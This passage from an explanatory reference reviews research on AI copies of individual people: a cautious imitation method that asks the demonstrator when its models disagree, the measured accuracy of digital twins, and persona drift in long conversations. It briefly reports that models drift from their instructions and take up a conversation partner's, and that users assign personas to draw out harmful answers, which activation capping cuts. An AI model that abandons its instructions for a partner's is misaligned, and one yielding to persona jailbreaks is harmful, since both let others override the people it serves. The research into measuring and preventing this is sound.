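3. **Take the minimum.** Give each action the lowest probability that any top model gives it.
4. **Ask with the remainder.** These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, the copy asks the demonstrator to choose.

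Take a manager who grants or refuses requests, and four models of that manager.

| Model | Posterior weight | Weight ÷ combined weight so far | Grant | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1.00 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 30% | 0.33 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| C | 8% | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| D | 2% | 0.02 | 0 | 1 |

With α = 0.1, the copy keeps A and B. Their minimum probability is 0.7 for granting and 0.1 for refusing, so the copy asks with probability 0.2. With α = 0.05, the copy also keeps C, which lowers the minimum for granting to 0.2, so it asks with probability 0.7. A smaller α therefore makes the copy more cautious but takes more of the manager's time.

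The copy asks because its models disagree, not because the manager is unpredictable. If every top model gave granting a probability of 0.9 and refusing 0.1, the minimum probabilities for the two actions would add up to 1 and the copy would never ask, even though it couldn't predict any single decision with certainty.

As long as the true model is among the top models, the copy never chooses an action by itself more often than the demonstrator would. If we include the times it asks, the probability of any action is at most (1 + θ) times the demonstrator's, where θ is the probability of asking, so the copy never takes an action that the demonstrator would never take.

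### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent at an expensive travel agency who recommends restaurants to three demanding clients. For each request, the agent decides whether the restaurant should have plenty of vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local dishes and a photogenic setting. Each client wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That makes 12 unknown probabilities and 3¹², or 531,441, possible models of the agent. A client leaves if the recommendations they have received are more than 100 times as likely under another set of probabilities as under the right one. So a client who always wants a Michelin star leaves after one recommendation without one.

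With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the copy asked an average of 487 times per 32,768-step run, and no client left in any of the 20 runs. Clients make a request in three steps out of eight, so the copy asked about roughly 4% of requests.

One run shows how cautious the copy was. By step 1,000, the agent had answered 44 questions about the second client and had asked for a Michelin star every time. A model that gives the star a probability of 2/3 assigns those answers a probability of (2/3)⁴⁴, or 1.8 × 10⁻⁸. That is still far above 10⁻¹⁴, so the copy kept such models. Its minimum probability for one combination of features was 0.11, although the true figure was 0.22. The minimums for all 16 combinations add up to about 0.37, so the copy still asked about this client 63% of the time.

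Most of the 487 questions go to learning about the three clients. If the true probability of a feature is 2/3, each "yes" doubles the odds that it is 2/3 rather than 1/3, and each "no" halves them, so the odds double about once every three answers. Reaching odds of 10¹⁴ to 1 takes about 47 doublings, which is about 140 answers per client, or 420 for all three. The number of questions therefore depends mainly on how much the copy has to learn about each client, and very little on how long it runs. A fourth client would add well over a hundred more.

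### What the theorems bound

The first theorem limits how much the copy asks. If θ is the probability of asking at each step, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

|A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions and w is the true model's prior weight. The sum is finite, so the copy asks less and less often, but it may never stop. If θ were 1/√t at step t, for example, the sum of the cubes would be finite, yet the copy would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps.

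With equal prior weights, the bound for the travel agency is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to be useful for a run of 32,768 steps. The 487 questions are therefore a measured result that the theorem doesn't predict.

The second theorem is much more informative. It guarantees that the true model stays among the top models for ever with probability at least 1 − α/w, so the chance of losing it in the travel agency is at most one in 190 million. Further theorems show that, as long as the true model stays in, the copy's choices converge to the demonstrator's, and the KL divergence between their histories, divided by the number of steps, tends to zero. This divergence is taken in the reverse order, like Li and colleagues' measure, so it is especially sensitive to things only the copy would do.

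The main result is that an event that would have been very unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout stays unlikely with the copy in charge. But the bound on the event's probability under the copy shrinks only with a power of the logarithm of its probability under the demonstrator. In a full-length travel-agency run, the bound is below 1 only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is less than about e^(−6 × 10¹⁹).

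The guarantee is strong for events that could never happen with the demonstrator in control. The copy can cause such an event only if the true model drops out of the top models, so the chance that it ever denies a star to the client who always wants one is at most one in 190 million, however long it runs. The method is therefore better at preventing what the person would never do than at keeping rare what they would rarely do.

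The results on KL divergence and unlikely events also require everyone to react to an action the same way whether the person or the copy chose it. A label like DigitalMe's could break this condition if clients treat labelled messages differently.

### When the conditions fail

All the theorems assume that the true demonstrator is among the models. Suppose a client wants a Michelin star on half of all nights, which none of the 531,441 models allows. The evidence then shifts at random between favoring a rate of 1/3 and favoring 2/3. After about 2,200 answers on average, one of the two models drops out by chance. The copy settles on the other, which is also wrong, and stops asking about that feature. The models can therefore agree and still be wrong. Cohen and colleagues admit that the assumption is often unrealistic, and they leave open whether a close approximation would be enough.

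A longer list of models is more likely to include the right one, but it makes the method impractical. Cohen and colleagues' theory allows a list of all programs whose running time is proportional to the length of their input, and the prior weight halves for every extra bit of program. If a 1,000-bit program described an analyst, its weight w would be around 10⁻³⁰¹. Since α must be smaller than w, the bound on asking would exceed 10¹²⁰⁰, and no computer could go through the programs one by one. Recordings made before the copy starts can raise the right model's weight considerably, but somebody still has to compute the posterior. The travel agency avoids this problem because it can update its 12 probabilities separately. An ensemble of five or ten neural networks is a practical substitute for the top models, but without these guarantees.

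The demonstrator must also remain reachable forever. Losing the demonstrator late in the run would matter little for the three known clients, because the copy has almost stopped asking about them. But before the demonstrator has answered any questions about a new client, all 81 models of that client have equal weight. Any combination that lacks a feature has a minimum probability of zero, because in some model the client always wants that feature. Only a restaurant with all four features keeps a positive probability, (1/3)⁴ or 1.2%. The copy should therefore ask 98.8% of the time, which it can't do if the demonstrator has gone.

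The developer must then decide what to do with the leftover probability. If the copy stays silent, the new client gets no recommendation 98.8% of the time, which the agent would never have allowed. If the developer scales up the copy's other probabilities so that they sum to 1, the copy recommends a restaurant with all four features every time. It still avoids anything that a top model rules out, but its choices can be far more one-sided than the agent's. If a colleague answers instead and the copy treats those answers as the agent's, the copy learns to imitate the colleague.

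If nobody answers the copy's questions, the posterior also stops changing, so disagreements between the models stay unresolved and the copy can keep making errors at a constant rate. Disagreement can still trigger an alarm, but it can't provide the agent's answer.

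## How models of individual people are built and how accurate they are

To model one person, developers usually start with a language model that has already learned how people in general write and choose, then add information about that person. The result is a *digital twin*, a model meant to answer or act as a named, real person would. Cohen and colleagues' copy instead chooses from an explicit list of models of the demonstrator, which nobody can write for a real analyst. Researchers mostly test twins with survey questions, because they can ask the person and the twin the same question.

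### Four ways to build a twin

The most direct method is to put the person's own words into a language model's prompt. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI voice interviewer ask 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. They then gave each transcript to the model and told it to imitate the person. The participants also filled in surveys, which can go into the prompt too.

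The test questions came from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. Twins built from interviews matched the person's answer 69.4% of the time, twins built from surveys 69.3%, and twins built from both 72.8%, so the two sources contain partly different information. Both sources miss whatever nobody asked about. The amount of text matters less, since randomly deleting 80% of each interview lowered accuracy only to 67.1%.

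A *compressed profile* replaces the record with a summary. This saves computation but discards the person's wording and any detail left out of the summary. The loss in accuracy can be small. When Park and colleagues reduced the interviews to bullet points, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 68.7%. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) got very similar results from a summary of 13,000 characters and a full survey record of about 128,000. But *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026), which built twins of 500 members of a German household panel, found an advantage for the full record. When all the available answers were used, each of its three models was more accurate with the original questions and answers than with a narrative summary.

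With *retrieval*, software searches the person's record for the entries most relevant to each new question and puts only those in the prompt. The record can be any length, but the twin never receives entries that the search misses. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, compared a search for shared words with a search for similar meanings. With GPT-5.4, adding either search to a profile raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a search that first infers which traits the answer to the new question may depend on, then looks for evidence of those traits in the person's other answers.

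*Fine-tuning*, which changes the model's weights, has produced results that at first seem to conflict. Park and colleagues raised an open-weight model's accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2% by training it on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the test questions. But Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, found that two models other researchers had fine-tuned on people's earlier survey answers were both worse at telling individuals apart than the same models without fine-tuning.

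This is probably because Park and colleagues trained on the same questions they tested, which is possible only if other people have already answered them. Ahn and colleagues also scored a model trained on 170 social-science studies. Its predictions accounted for 7.6% of the variation between people in those studies and 0.7% in 40 new ones. A copy of an analyst mostly has to answer new questions, such as those in a client's next email.

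### Test-retest agreement and normalised accuracy

People don't always give the same answer when asked the same question again, so it would be unfair to expect a twin to match every answer. *Test-retest agreement* is how often a person repeats their earlier answer, and *normalised accuracy* is the twin's agreement with the person divided by this figure.

Park and colleagues brought the measure into research on twins by asking their participants the same questions again after two weeks. In the first version of their paper, which appeared in 2024 as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, twins built from interviews gave the person's answer about 69% of the time, and people repeated their own answer about 81% of the time:

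0.69 / 0.81 = 0.85.

The twins' answers differed from the person's 31% of the time, so the widely quoted 85% is not the share of answers they got right.

The November 2026 version uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and excludes 27 questions that overlapped with the interview. Test-retest agreement on the remaining 150 questions was 79.5%. The last column of the table is scaled so that giving the most common answer scores 0% and matching test-retest agreement scores 100%.

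| Information about the person | Agreement | Normalised accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always the sample's most common answer) | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| A paragraph the person wrote | 59.7% | 0.75 | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Survey | 69.3% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| Interview and survey, fine-tuned open-weight model | 75.2% | 0.95 | 79% |

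A program with no information about anyone gets a normalised accuracy of 0.75 on this test. A score of 0.87 is therefore only about halfway from that baseline to the person's own consistency.

Normalised accuracy can also exceed 1. The driver who brakes at 70% of amber lights makes the same choice on two occasions with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. A copy that always brakes agrees with the driver 70% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.70/0.58, or 1.21. A copy that brakes at 70% of lights gets 1.00. The copy that removes the driver's inconsistency therefore scores higher than the one that reproduces it, even though the first copy's KL divergence from the driver is infinite.

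### A model that predicts the average person

Toubia and colleagues collected Twin-2K-500, a public dataset for building and testing digital twins. As Kinzinger and Hartmann describe it, 2,058 Americans answered questions in four waves on topics including their personality, cognitive abilities and economic preferences. Each twin is built from a person's answers to 500 questions, and 88 questions, grouped into 17 tasks, are held out for testing. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the standard twins reached an accuracy of 71.7%, or 87.7% of the test-retest accuracy.

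Studies of these models usually measure accuracy by how close a prediction is to the person's answer, not by whether the two match exactly. On a scale from 1 to 7, a prediction that is one point off scores 1 − 1/6, or 83%. A model can therefore score well by predicting the average answer for everybody. Suppose five people answer a question, and two models predict their answers.

| | Ana | Ben | Cem | Dora | Eve | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
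|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual answer | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | | |
| Average-person model | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 87% | 0 |
| Twins that are one point too high | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 83% | 1 |

The average-person model is off by 0.8 points on average, so its accuracy is 1 − 0.8/6, or 87%. It predicts the same score for everyone, so it gives no information about how the five people differ. Its correlation is therefore undefined, and Peng and colleagues count it as zero. The twins in the last row rank the five people in the correct order but have lower accuracy.

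Ahn and colleagues tested this baseline on real data, using other participants' average answer to each question. On Twin-2K-500, the baseline scored 75.6%, compared with 72.7% for the twins and 81.6% for the retest. It also beat the language models on three other datasets, by 1.1 to 1.9 points. Buyers told that a twin has a normalised accuracy of 0.89 should therefore know that the average answer scores 0.93 on the same questions.

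Some of what the twins fail to predict could be noise that no model can predict. To estimate how much, Ahn and colleagues took the questions that participants had answered twice, about four weeks apart, and subtracted the average answer to each question, leaving each person's deviation from the average. About 61% of the variance in these deviations was stable between the two occasions.

Only 6 of those 61 percentage points came from a general tendency to give higher or lower answers. The other 55 were specific to the person and the question. For example, someone might like jazz more than most people do but like cilantro less. The twins recovered about a tenth of this specific part, while the person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%. People's particular preferences are thus fairly stable, but current models can infer little about them from records about other subjects.

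The twins of Park and colleagues do beat guessing the most common answer, by as much as 13.5 percentage points. Newer models probably aren't the main reason, because their 2024 interview twins used an older model and did about as well. A more likely reason is that the records covered more of the test. The interviews contained the answer to about one test question in ten and a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. Ahn and colleagues found a similar pattern within Twin-2K-500, where twins recovered 13.4 percentage points of the variance on ten questions about policies the person supports, but 0.4 points on 29 other questions.

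### Five distortions in new studies

Peng and colleagues gave the Twin-2K-500 twins a harder test. They invited the original participants to 19 new studies, on topics such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation, and asked the twins the same questions. They had registered all 164 outcomes in advance, so they couldn't pick favourable ones afterwards.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
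|---|---|---|
| None, with random answers instead of a language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Adding hundreds of answers to the 14 demographic facts raised accuracy by 0.002, which was not statistically significant. The correlation improved more clearly, but at 0.197 the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues note that the first version of *Generative Agent Simulations* reported much higher correlations because it calculated them across questions for each person. That method also inflates the score of the average-person model, since some questions get high answers from almost everyone.

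They group the twins' errors into five distortions:

- **Insufficient individuation.** Twins varied less than people on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, their answers lay 0.252 from those of the people they imitated, but only 0.175 from those of the same model with no personal information.
- **Stereotyping.** The answers lay closer still, at 0.132, to those of twins that had only the demographic facts.
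- **Representation bias.** Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
- **Ideological bias.** Twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, and were also more accepting of algorithms in hiring.
- **Hyper-rationality.** Twins tended to show perfect knowledge on factual questions and to choose more strategically than people.

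Richer records reduce some of these distortions. When the prompt included both the interview and the survey, Park and colleagues' twins agreed with the person each one modeled on 73% of answers and with a generic twin on 64%, so they were no longer closest to the base model. The richer records did not make the twins' choices any less overly rational.

### Later answers and unusual people

Most of these tests compare twins with answers from about the same period as the records. Jia and colleagues came closer to the situation after handover by building twins from Dutch people's survey answers from before 2023 and predicting the same people's answers from 2023 onwards. On recurring questions about topics such as health, work and politics, GPT-5.4 gave the person's exact answer 47.8% of the time without any personal information, and 53.1% of the time with a profile and retrieval by meaning. The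 best setting they tested reached 53.6%.

Personal information improved predictions for the group as a whole much more than predictions for individuals. For GPT-5.4, it reduced the distance between the twins' distribution of answers to a question and people's actual distribution from 0.530 to 0.306, measured with a relative of KL divergence that is always finite. But the twins didn't reproduce which people resemble each other. When Jia and colleagues clustered people and twins separately by their answers, the two sets of clusters agreed at close to chance level in nearly every setting. Twins were also least accurate for people with rare patterns of answers.

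*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in models that read a person's Facebook posts and filled in a 60-item personality questionnaire as that person. The posts didn't consistently improve the predictions over having no posts, and longer excerpts didn't systematically help. Errors were lower for people with middling scores, for whom a central guess is never far off. For people with very high or very low scores, the models often stayed near the centre, or did well at one end of the scale and badly at the other. A low average error can therefore hide a poor fit for the people who differ most from the average. The study used old models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, so newer ones may do better.

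Kinzinger and Hartmann report much better results for their German twins, with a correlation across people of up to 0.590 and an accuracy of up to 78.8%. Their held-out questions came from the same household survey as the answers in the prompt, which probably made the held-out answers easier to infer than those in the new studies by Peng and colleagues. If so, a twin's score depends at least as much on how closely the test resembles the records as on how the developer built the twin.

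### Writing in the person's voice

A model that imitates an analyst also has to write, which multiple-choice surveys don't test. In *TwinVoice*, Du, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave models a person's past messages and a new message to answer. In one version, the model had to pick the person's real reply from four options, so guessing would score 25%. In the other, the model wrote a reply, and a second model judged whether that reply or one of three wrong ones suited the person best.

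The best model picked the real reply in 76.2% of cases, but the best score for writing a reply was only 48.5%. Both figures are averages over Chinese microblog users, Telegram users and characters in novels. The novels raise the first figure considerably, since the best model chose correctly for 90.2% of the characters' lines and only 53.9% of the microblog replies. People also find the microblog task hard, as human annotators averaged 64% on a sample of 50 cases, compared with 60% for GPT-5.

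Models were best at reproducing a person's vocabulary and opinions, and worst at tone and at recalling personal facts. A copy might therefore express the analyst's opinions in the analyst's favourite words, but be too curt with a client or forget an earlier promise. Readers who recognise the vocabulary may trust the copy's messages more than they should.

### From answers to actions

What people say in an interview may differ from what they do when something is at stake. Park and colleagues tested this with five economic games played for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with another player. They put all choices on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average distance between the twin's choice and the person's.

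| Prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| The person's own choice two weeks later | 0.21 |
| Demographic twin | 0.27 |
| Average choice in the sample | 0.28 |
| Interview twin | 0.28 |
| Survey twin | 0.29 |
| Twin with interview and survey | 0.29 |
| Random choice | 0.39 |

The differences between the twins were not statistically significant, and none predicted choices reliably better than the sample average. Adding a two-hour interview had raised accuracy on survey questions by nine percentage points, but it did not improve predictions here. Fine-tuning lowered the error to 0.24, but mostly because the fine-tuned model predicted the same answer for nearly everyone.

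Park and colleagues suspect that interviews reveal how people see themselves and what they value, but not how they act on those values when money or reputation is involved. The twins' excessive rationality adds to the problem. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) likewise found that twins behaved more like *Homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory, than like human decision-makers.

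Records of behaviour may work better than self-descriptions for modelling a person. Park and colleagues cite research in which a model accurately predicted someone's later behaviour from a log of their everyday computer use. An analyst's sent mail is closer to such a log than to an interview, so a copy may be able to learn more from it than these games suggest. But the games are short and fully explained, whereas a work decision often depends on facts that no record contains.

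Peng and colleagues list negotiating, working and dating on someone's behalf among the uses that attract developers to twins. But none of these studies compared decisions people actually delegated to a twin with what they would have decided themselves, so the games are still the closest evidence.

### The error on the first day

Earlier examples in this reference assumed that a copy errs on 1% of decisions. The best twins without fine-tuning on the test questions differ from the person on about 27% of General Social Survey answers, while the person differs from their own earlier answers on about 21%. The twin's error therefore exceeds the person's own inconsistency by nearly 7 percentage points before any drift. If agreement were independent across answers, the twin would match all ten answers in a run 4% of the time, and the person would repeat all ten 10% of the time. With a per-step error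 of 27%, the quadratic bound on compounding error is uninformative for runs longer than three decisions.

A copy may well disagree with the person it imitates less often on office work than on a survey of attitudes, because any competent colleague would make many office decisions the same way. A low overall rate of disagreement could therefore be misleading. Suppose 90% of an analyst's decisions are routine and the copy gets all of them right, but it matches the analyst on only half of the rest, which are yes-or-no decisions that depend on the analyst's own judgement. The copy agrees with the analyst 95% of the time overall but does no better than chance on the decisions that depend on that judgement. A developer can check for this before handover by having a colleague answer the same cases without consulting the analyst. If the colleague agrees with the analyst as often as the copy does,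 the 95% is no evidence that the copy has learned anything about the analyst in particular.

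## How an imitated character drifts in long use

Most accuracy figures for digital twins come from single questions put to a fresh model. A copy that answers an analyst's mail has to stay in character through hundreds of messages, while clients' words and its own replies pile up in its context. Language models often lose an assigned character along the way. Even a copy that gets every figure right can show this persona drift, sounding and choosing less and less like the analyst.

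### The first measurement

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues had two instances of the same chatbot talk to each other. Each had its own system prompt, the opening instructions for how to behave, such as "Always reply in French". For each round, the researchers replaced the partner's message with a test question and had a short program score the answer from 0 to 1. For the French prompt, the score was how likely the answer was to be in French. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B's scores fell clearly within eight rounds. The chatbot also began to follow its partner's instructions. An agent trained to imitate a terse analyst might similarly pick up a gushing client's tone.

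Li and colleagues suspected that *attention decay* causes the drift. Each time a language model produces a word, it divides a fixed amount of attention across all the text so far. In a smaller LLaMA2 model, the share that went to the system prompt stayed almost level within a reply but dropped sharply from one reply to the next. Li and colleagues acknowledged that they had shown only that this drop and the drift occur together.

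They then raised the prompt's share of attention from π to π^k, with k between 0 and 1, and scaled down the rest of the attention to compensate. With k = 0.5, for example, a share of 4% becomes 20%. When both methods lowered the score on a general-knowledge test by the same amount, this one kept the chatbot at least as close to its instructions as repeating the prompt did, although repetition worked better late in the conversation. The result fits the attention explanation but doesn't prove it, because extra attention might strengthen an instruction even if something else had weakened it.

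### Four ways to measure drift

Drift can be measured by giving the copy the same questionnaire repeatedly or by having judges rate samples of its behaviour. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues used both methods in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), on simulated students with ADHD who chatted with a friend about their school day. After every three exchanges, the student filled in a 12-item ADHD scale, scored from 0 to 36. Three language models that didn't know the assigned character rated the latest exchanges on the same scale.

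When the model played students with strong symptoms, its self-ratings changed by 0.1 points over nine exchanges, while the judges' ratings fell by 4.0. A questionnaire can miss drift because its questions are directly about the traits in the description, which prompts the model to recall them. Judges can rate only what comes up in the conversation. When fixed questions repeatedly brought up classroom situations, the judges' ratings fell by only 0.1 points. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues note that the ratings may have fallen in the free conversations because there were fewer occasions to show the character, not because it had faded.

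A judge can also check each line against the description or against the copy's earlier lines. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model for both checks. The model's judgments of whether a line fitted the description matched those of human raters in 75% to 90% of cases, depending on the task. Checking lines only against earlier ones would miss a copy that was out of character from the start and never contradicted itself.

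A third method measures *distance from a baseline answer*. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, ask the model about its character's concerns, emotions and motivations before a conversation and again during it. Software converts each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computes

drift = 1 − cos(angle between the two vectors).

The result is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. This measure needs no judge, but it can reflect wording rather than substance. The vectors for "I would approve this supplier" and "I would not approve this supplier" may be closer together than those for two differently worded approvals.

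The fourth method measures the model's internal activity. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded this activity as vectors. For each model, they subtracted the average vector for the roles from the average for its default behaviour as a helpful assistant. The resulting direction is the *Assistant Axis*. The *projection* of a reply's activity onto this axis is a single number that measures how assistant-like the model is at that moment.

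The projection requires access to the model's internals, and it misses any change at right angles to the axis. The angel and demon characters, for example, lie at a similar distance from the assistant, but models playing a demon gave more harmful answers. A copy that drifted from the analyst's character to a colleague's might not move along the axis.

### Which conversations drift

Lu and colleagues had language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 on each of four subjects. The models being tested stayed within the assistant's usual range during coding and writing help, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

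The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved from the previous reply's. The model's position therefore depended mostly on what the user had just said, although a user's messages also depend on the earlier conversation.

Lu and colleagues used *activation capping* to keep a model from drifting. Software adds the axis direction only when the projection falls below a chosen minimum, and adds just enough to bring it back to that minimum. When users tried to get harmful answers by assigning the model a persona, capping cut the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60%. It did not lower overall scores on four ability tests.

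The same cap could damage a copy of a person, because it pulls the copy towards the standard assistant rather than the analyst. A developer could instead look for a direction that represents the analyst. But if the data used to find it came from the copy's own imitation of the analyst, capping would also preserve the mistakes in that imitation.

In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied much longer use. They collected 57 real work sessions, mostly programming, with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. In their *snapshot-then-probe* method, they freeze a session at some point, ask a question in a separate branch and then discard the branch, so the question can't influence the rest of the session. A typical question is "What's your favorite programming language and why?" The standard assistant replies that it has no preferences, while a model deep in a session may choose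 Python.

A language model scored the answers from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). The drift gap is the score after meaningless filler text minus the score after a real session of the same length. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap was 2.23 − 1.40 = 0.83.

Ding and colleagues tested 23 models on one session of 9,643 agent steps. The gaps ranged from −0.15 to +0.83 for the 22 models tested at all 12 positions, and 17 of the 23 had a gap of at least 0.30. Neither the developer nor the use of extended reasoning predicted the size of the gap. There was almost no gap on plain factual questions such as 7 times 8. Claude wrote the session, so for most of the models the gap measures a reaction to another model's manner.

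The absolute size of the gap also depends on the judge. When Claude Sonnet 5 went through all 57 sessions, five judges put its average gap between −0.116 and +0.166, so it's unclear whether the model drifted at all. The judges agreed more on how the models ranked by drift. Newer models aren't all steadier, since Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 had one of 0.01.

### Why coding looks stable in one study and not in the other

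The choice of models explains part of the disagreement. Llama 3.3 70B was stable during coding in Lu and colleagues' study and had a gap of −0.03 in Ding and colleagues' panel. But Qwen 3 32B was also stable in Lu and colleagues' study, yet it drifted in all 57 sessions in Ding and colleagues' panel, with an average gap of 0.47.

Length is probably not the main reason either. Ding and colleagues closely sampled the early part of a session for four Claude models. Three had a gap of at least 0.64 by step 25, and the fourth never showed a clear one.

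A more likely reason is that the researchers measured different kinds of replies. Lu and colleagues measured the model's replies to coding requests, which tend to keep it close to the assistant. Ding and colleagues interrupted the work to ask the model about itself, and Lu and colleagues had found that such questions move models away from the assistant. The questions can't be the whole explanation, because the models answered the same ones differently after filler text, so something about a real session also affected their answers.

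The two measures can also move in opposite directions. When Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen's internal activity back along the Assistant Axis after a session, the projection recovered but the judged score fell by 0.24 points. A model can therefore look stable on the axis and still answer personal questions differently. Similarly, an agent trained to imitate an analyst might handle routine mail steadily for months, then give a different answer than it would have given at the start when a client first asks for its opinion.

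### When the other speaker is also a model

If a client also uses an agent, the analyst's copy may spend long stretches talking to another model. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted each reply into a vector and subtracted the average for the topic. When a model debated itself, its replies moved towards a region typical of that model, which they call an *attractor*, whatever the topic. The pattern also appeared when the debaters had no assigned side, and it recurred in repeated runs.

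The numerical score for how well the regions separate is weaker evidence than the plots and repeated runs. It divides the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own. Ko and Geiping treat values above 1 as separation, but two models with identical sets of final replies would score 2. The measured scores ran from 1.50 to 4.08.

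In debates between different models, Claude Haiku drew its partners strongly towards its own style, including its habit of commenting on the conversation, while GPT-4.1 nano easily adopted its partners' style. Ko and Geiping also cite an extreme case that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which more than 90% of conversations between two instances of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with hardly any words. None of these models was imitating a particular person, so it's uncertain how well a detailed description of an analyst would prevent such drift.

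### The shape of the curve

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reports the steepest measured decline. In 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, four models played students with ADHD, and four language models rated the symptoms from 0 to 54. Without correction, the average score fell from 27.5 in the first four turns to 7.6 in the last four. It dropped by about 8 points between the first two ratings, then by about 2.4 points every four turns, and was still falling at the end.

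In the coding sessions, by contrast, the gap appeared early and then stayed level or shrank slightly. Leins and colleagues also cite work by Dongre and colleagues (2025) in which drift levelled off. Leins and colleagues suggest that in task-oriented conversations the partner's requests keep returning to the goal, whereas the simulated friend never mentioned the student's assigned traits. The student also had to sustain a character unlike the model's default, as a copy of an analyst must, while the coding agent started from that default.

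These curves show the drift at a given moment, whereas the growth laws for copying errors describe a total over a whole run. To compare them, suppose the drift jumps to a level D and stays there. Its total over T decisions is then D × T, which is linear in T. If the drift instead grows by r at every decision, the total is rT(T + 1)/2, which grows with T² like the classical bound on compounding error. That can't continue for long, because the drift stops growing once the character has faded completely. At 2.4 points per four turns, the student would lose its last 7.6 points in about 13 more turns.

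This drift also differs from compounding error in its cause. Ding and colleagues found about the same gap when they replaced the session with an unrelated one or shuffled its contents, so the drift doesn't depend on a particular chain of mistakes. It may also be reversible. If the latest message largely determines a model's position on the Assistant Axis, a return to practical questions should bring it back, whereas a car that compounding error has steered into a ditch stays there. Conversations between two models are closer to compounding error, since each reply becomes the other model's next input.

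### Remedies

Leins and colleagues tested three kinds of correction. The table gives a range for any correction they tried both on a fixed schedule and only after the ratings had moved by a set amount. The timing made no consistent difference.

| Correction | Score in turns 1–4 | Score in turns 25–28 | Later decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Two-sentence reminder of the character | 26.6–26.9 | 10.6–10.9 | 22–27% |
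| Full description repeated | 26.2–26.3 | 12.9–13.2 | 35–38% |
| Instruction aimed at the observed lapse | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

To write the targeted instructions, another language model compared the latest ratings with those from the first four turns and described in two to four sentences what the student was doing too much or too little. The score still fell by nearly 8 points, mostly before the first instruction could take effect. The 87% may also be inflated, because the instructions were based on the same 18 items that the judges used to score the result.

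Ding and colleagues inserted a short exchange reminding the model that it was an AI assistant without preferences and showing it how to answer briefly. This raised Claude Sonnet 5's average score from 1.54 to 2.91 out of 3. Similar exchanges about unrelated matters, such as unit conversion, raised it to between 1.90 and 2.16, so part of the benefit came from the interruption itself. Giving the instruction once before the session and again just before the question worked slightly better, raising the score to 2.99.

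The reminder still worked about 100 messages later, whereas the corrections in Leins and colleagues' experiment wore off quickly. One likely reason is that the reminder stayed in the context, while Leins and colleagues removed each correction after a single reply. A copy of an analyst would need a different reminder, since telling it that it has no preferences would erase much of what it is supposed to imitate.

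Changes to memory have had mixed effects on drift. Coding agents *compact* long sessions by replacing older material with a summary. Across 169 compactions, the average drift gap changed by only −0.03, so a shorter context didn't restore the original character. Luo and Laban instead changed the labels in the history so that each model saw every message as either its own or its partner's. In conversations of up to 20 messages, this reduced drift in all three models they tested, and human checkers found no remaining cases of one speaker mirroring the other. Leins and colleagues cite a system by Deng and colleagues (2026) that made characters in long stories considerably more stable by keeping knowledge about the character in separate memory stores and correcting failures.

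Training can make a character drift less. Abdulhai and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, rewarding it whenever the judge found that a line fitted the assigned description. Compared with the untrained model, the consistency score rose by 58.5% in open conversation, 20.6% for simulated students and 37.6% for simulated therapy patients. The score stayed high in longer conversations of up to 60 turns.

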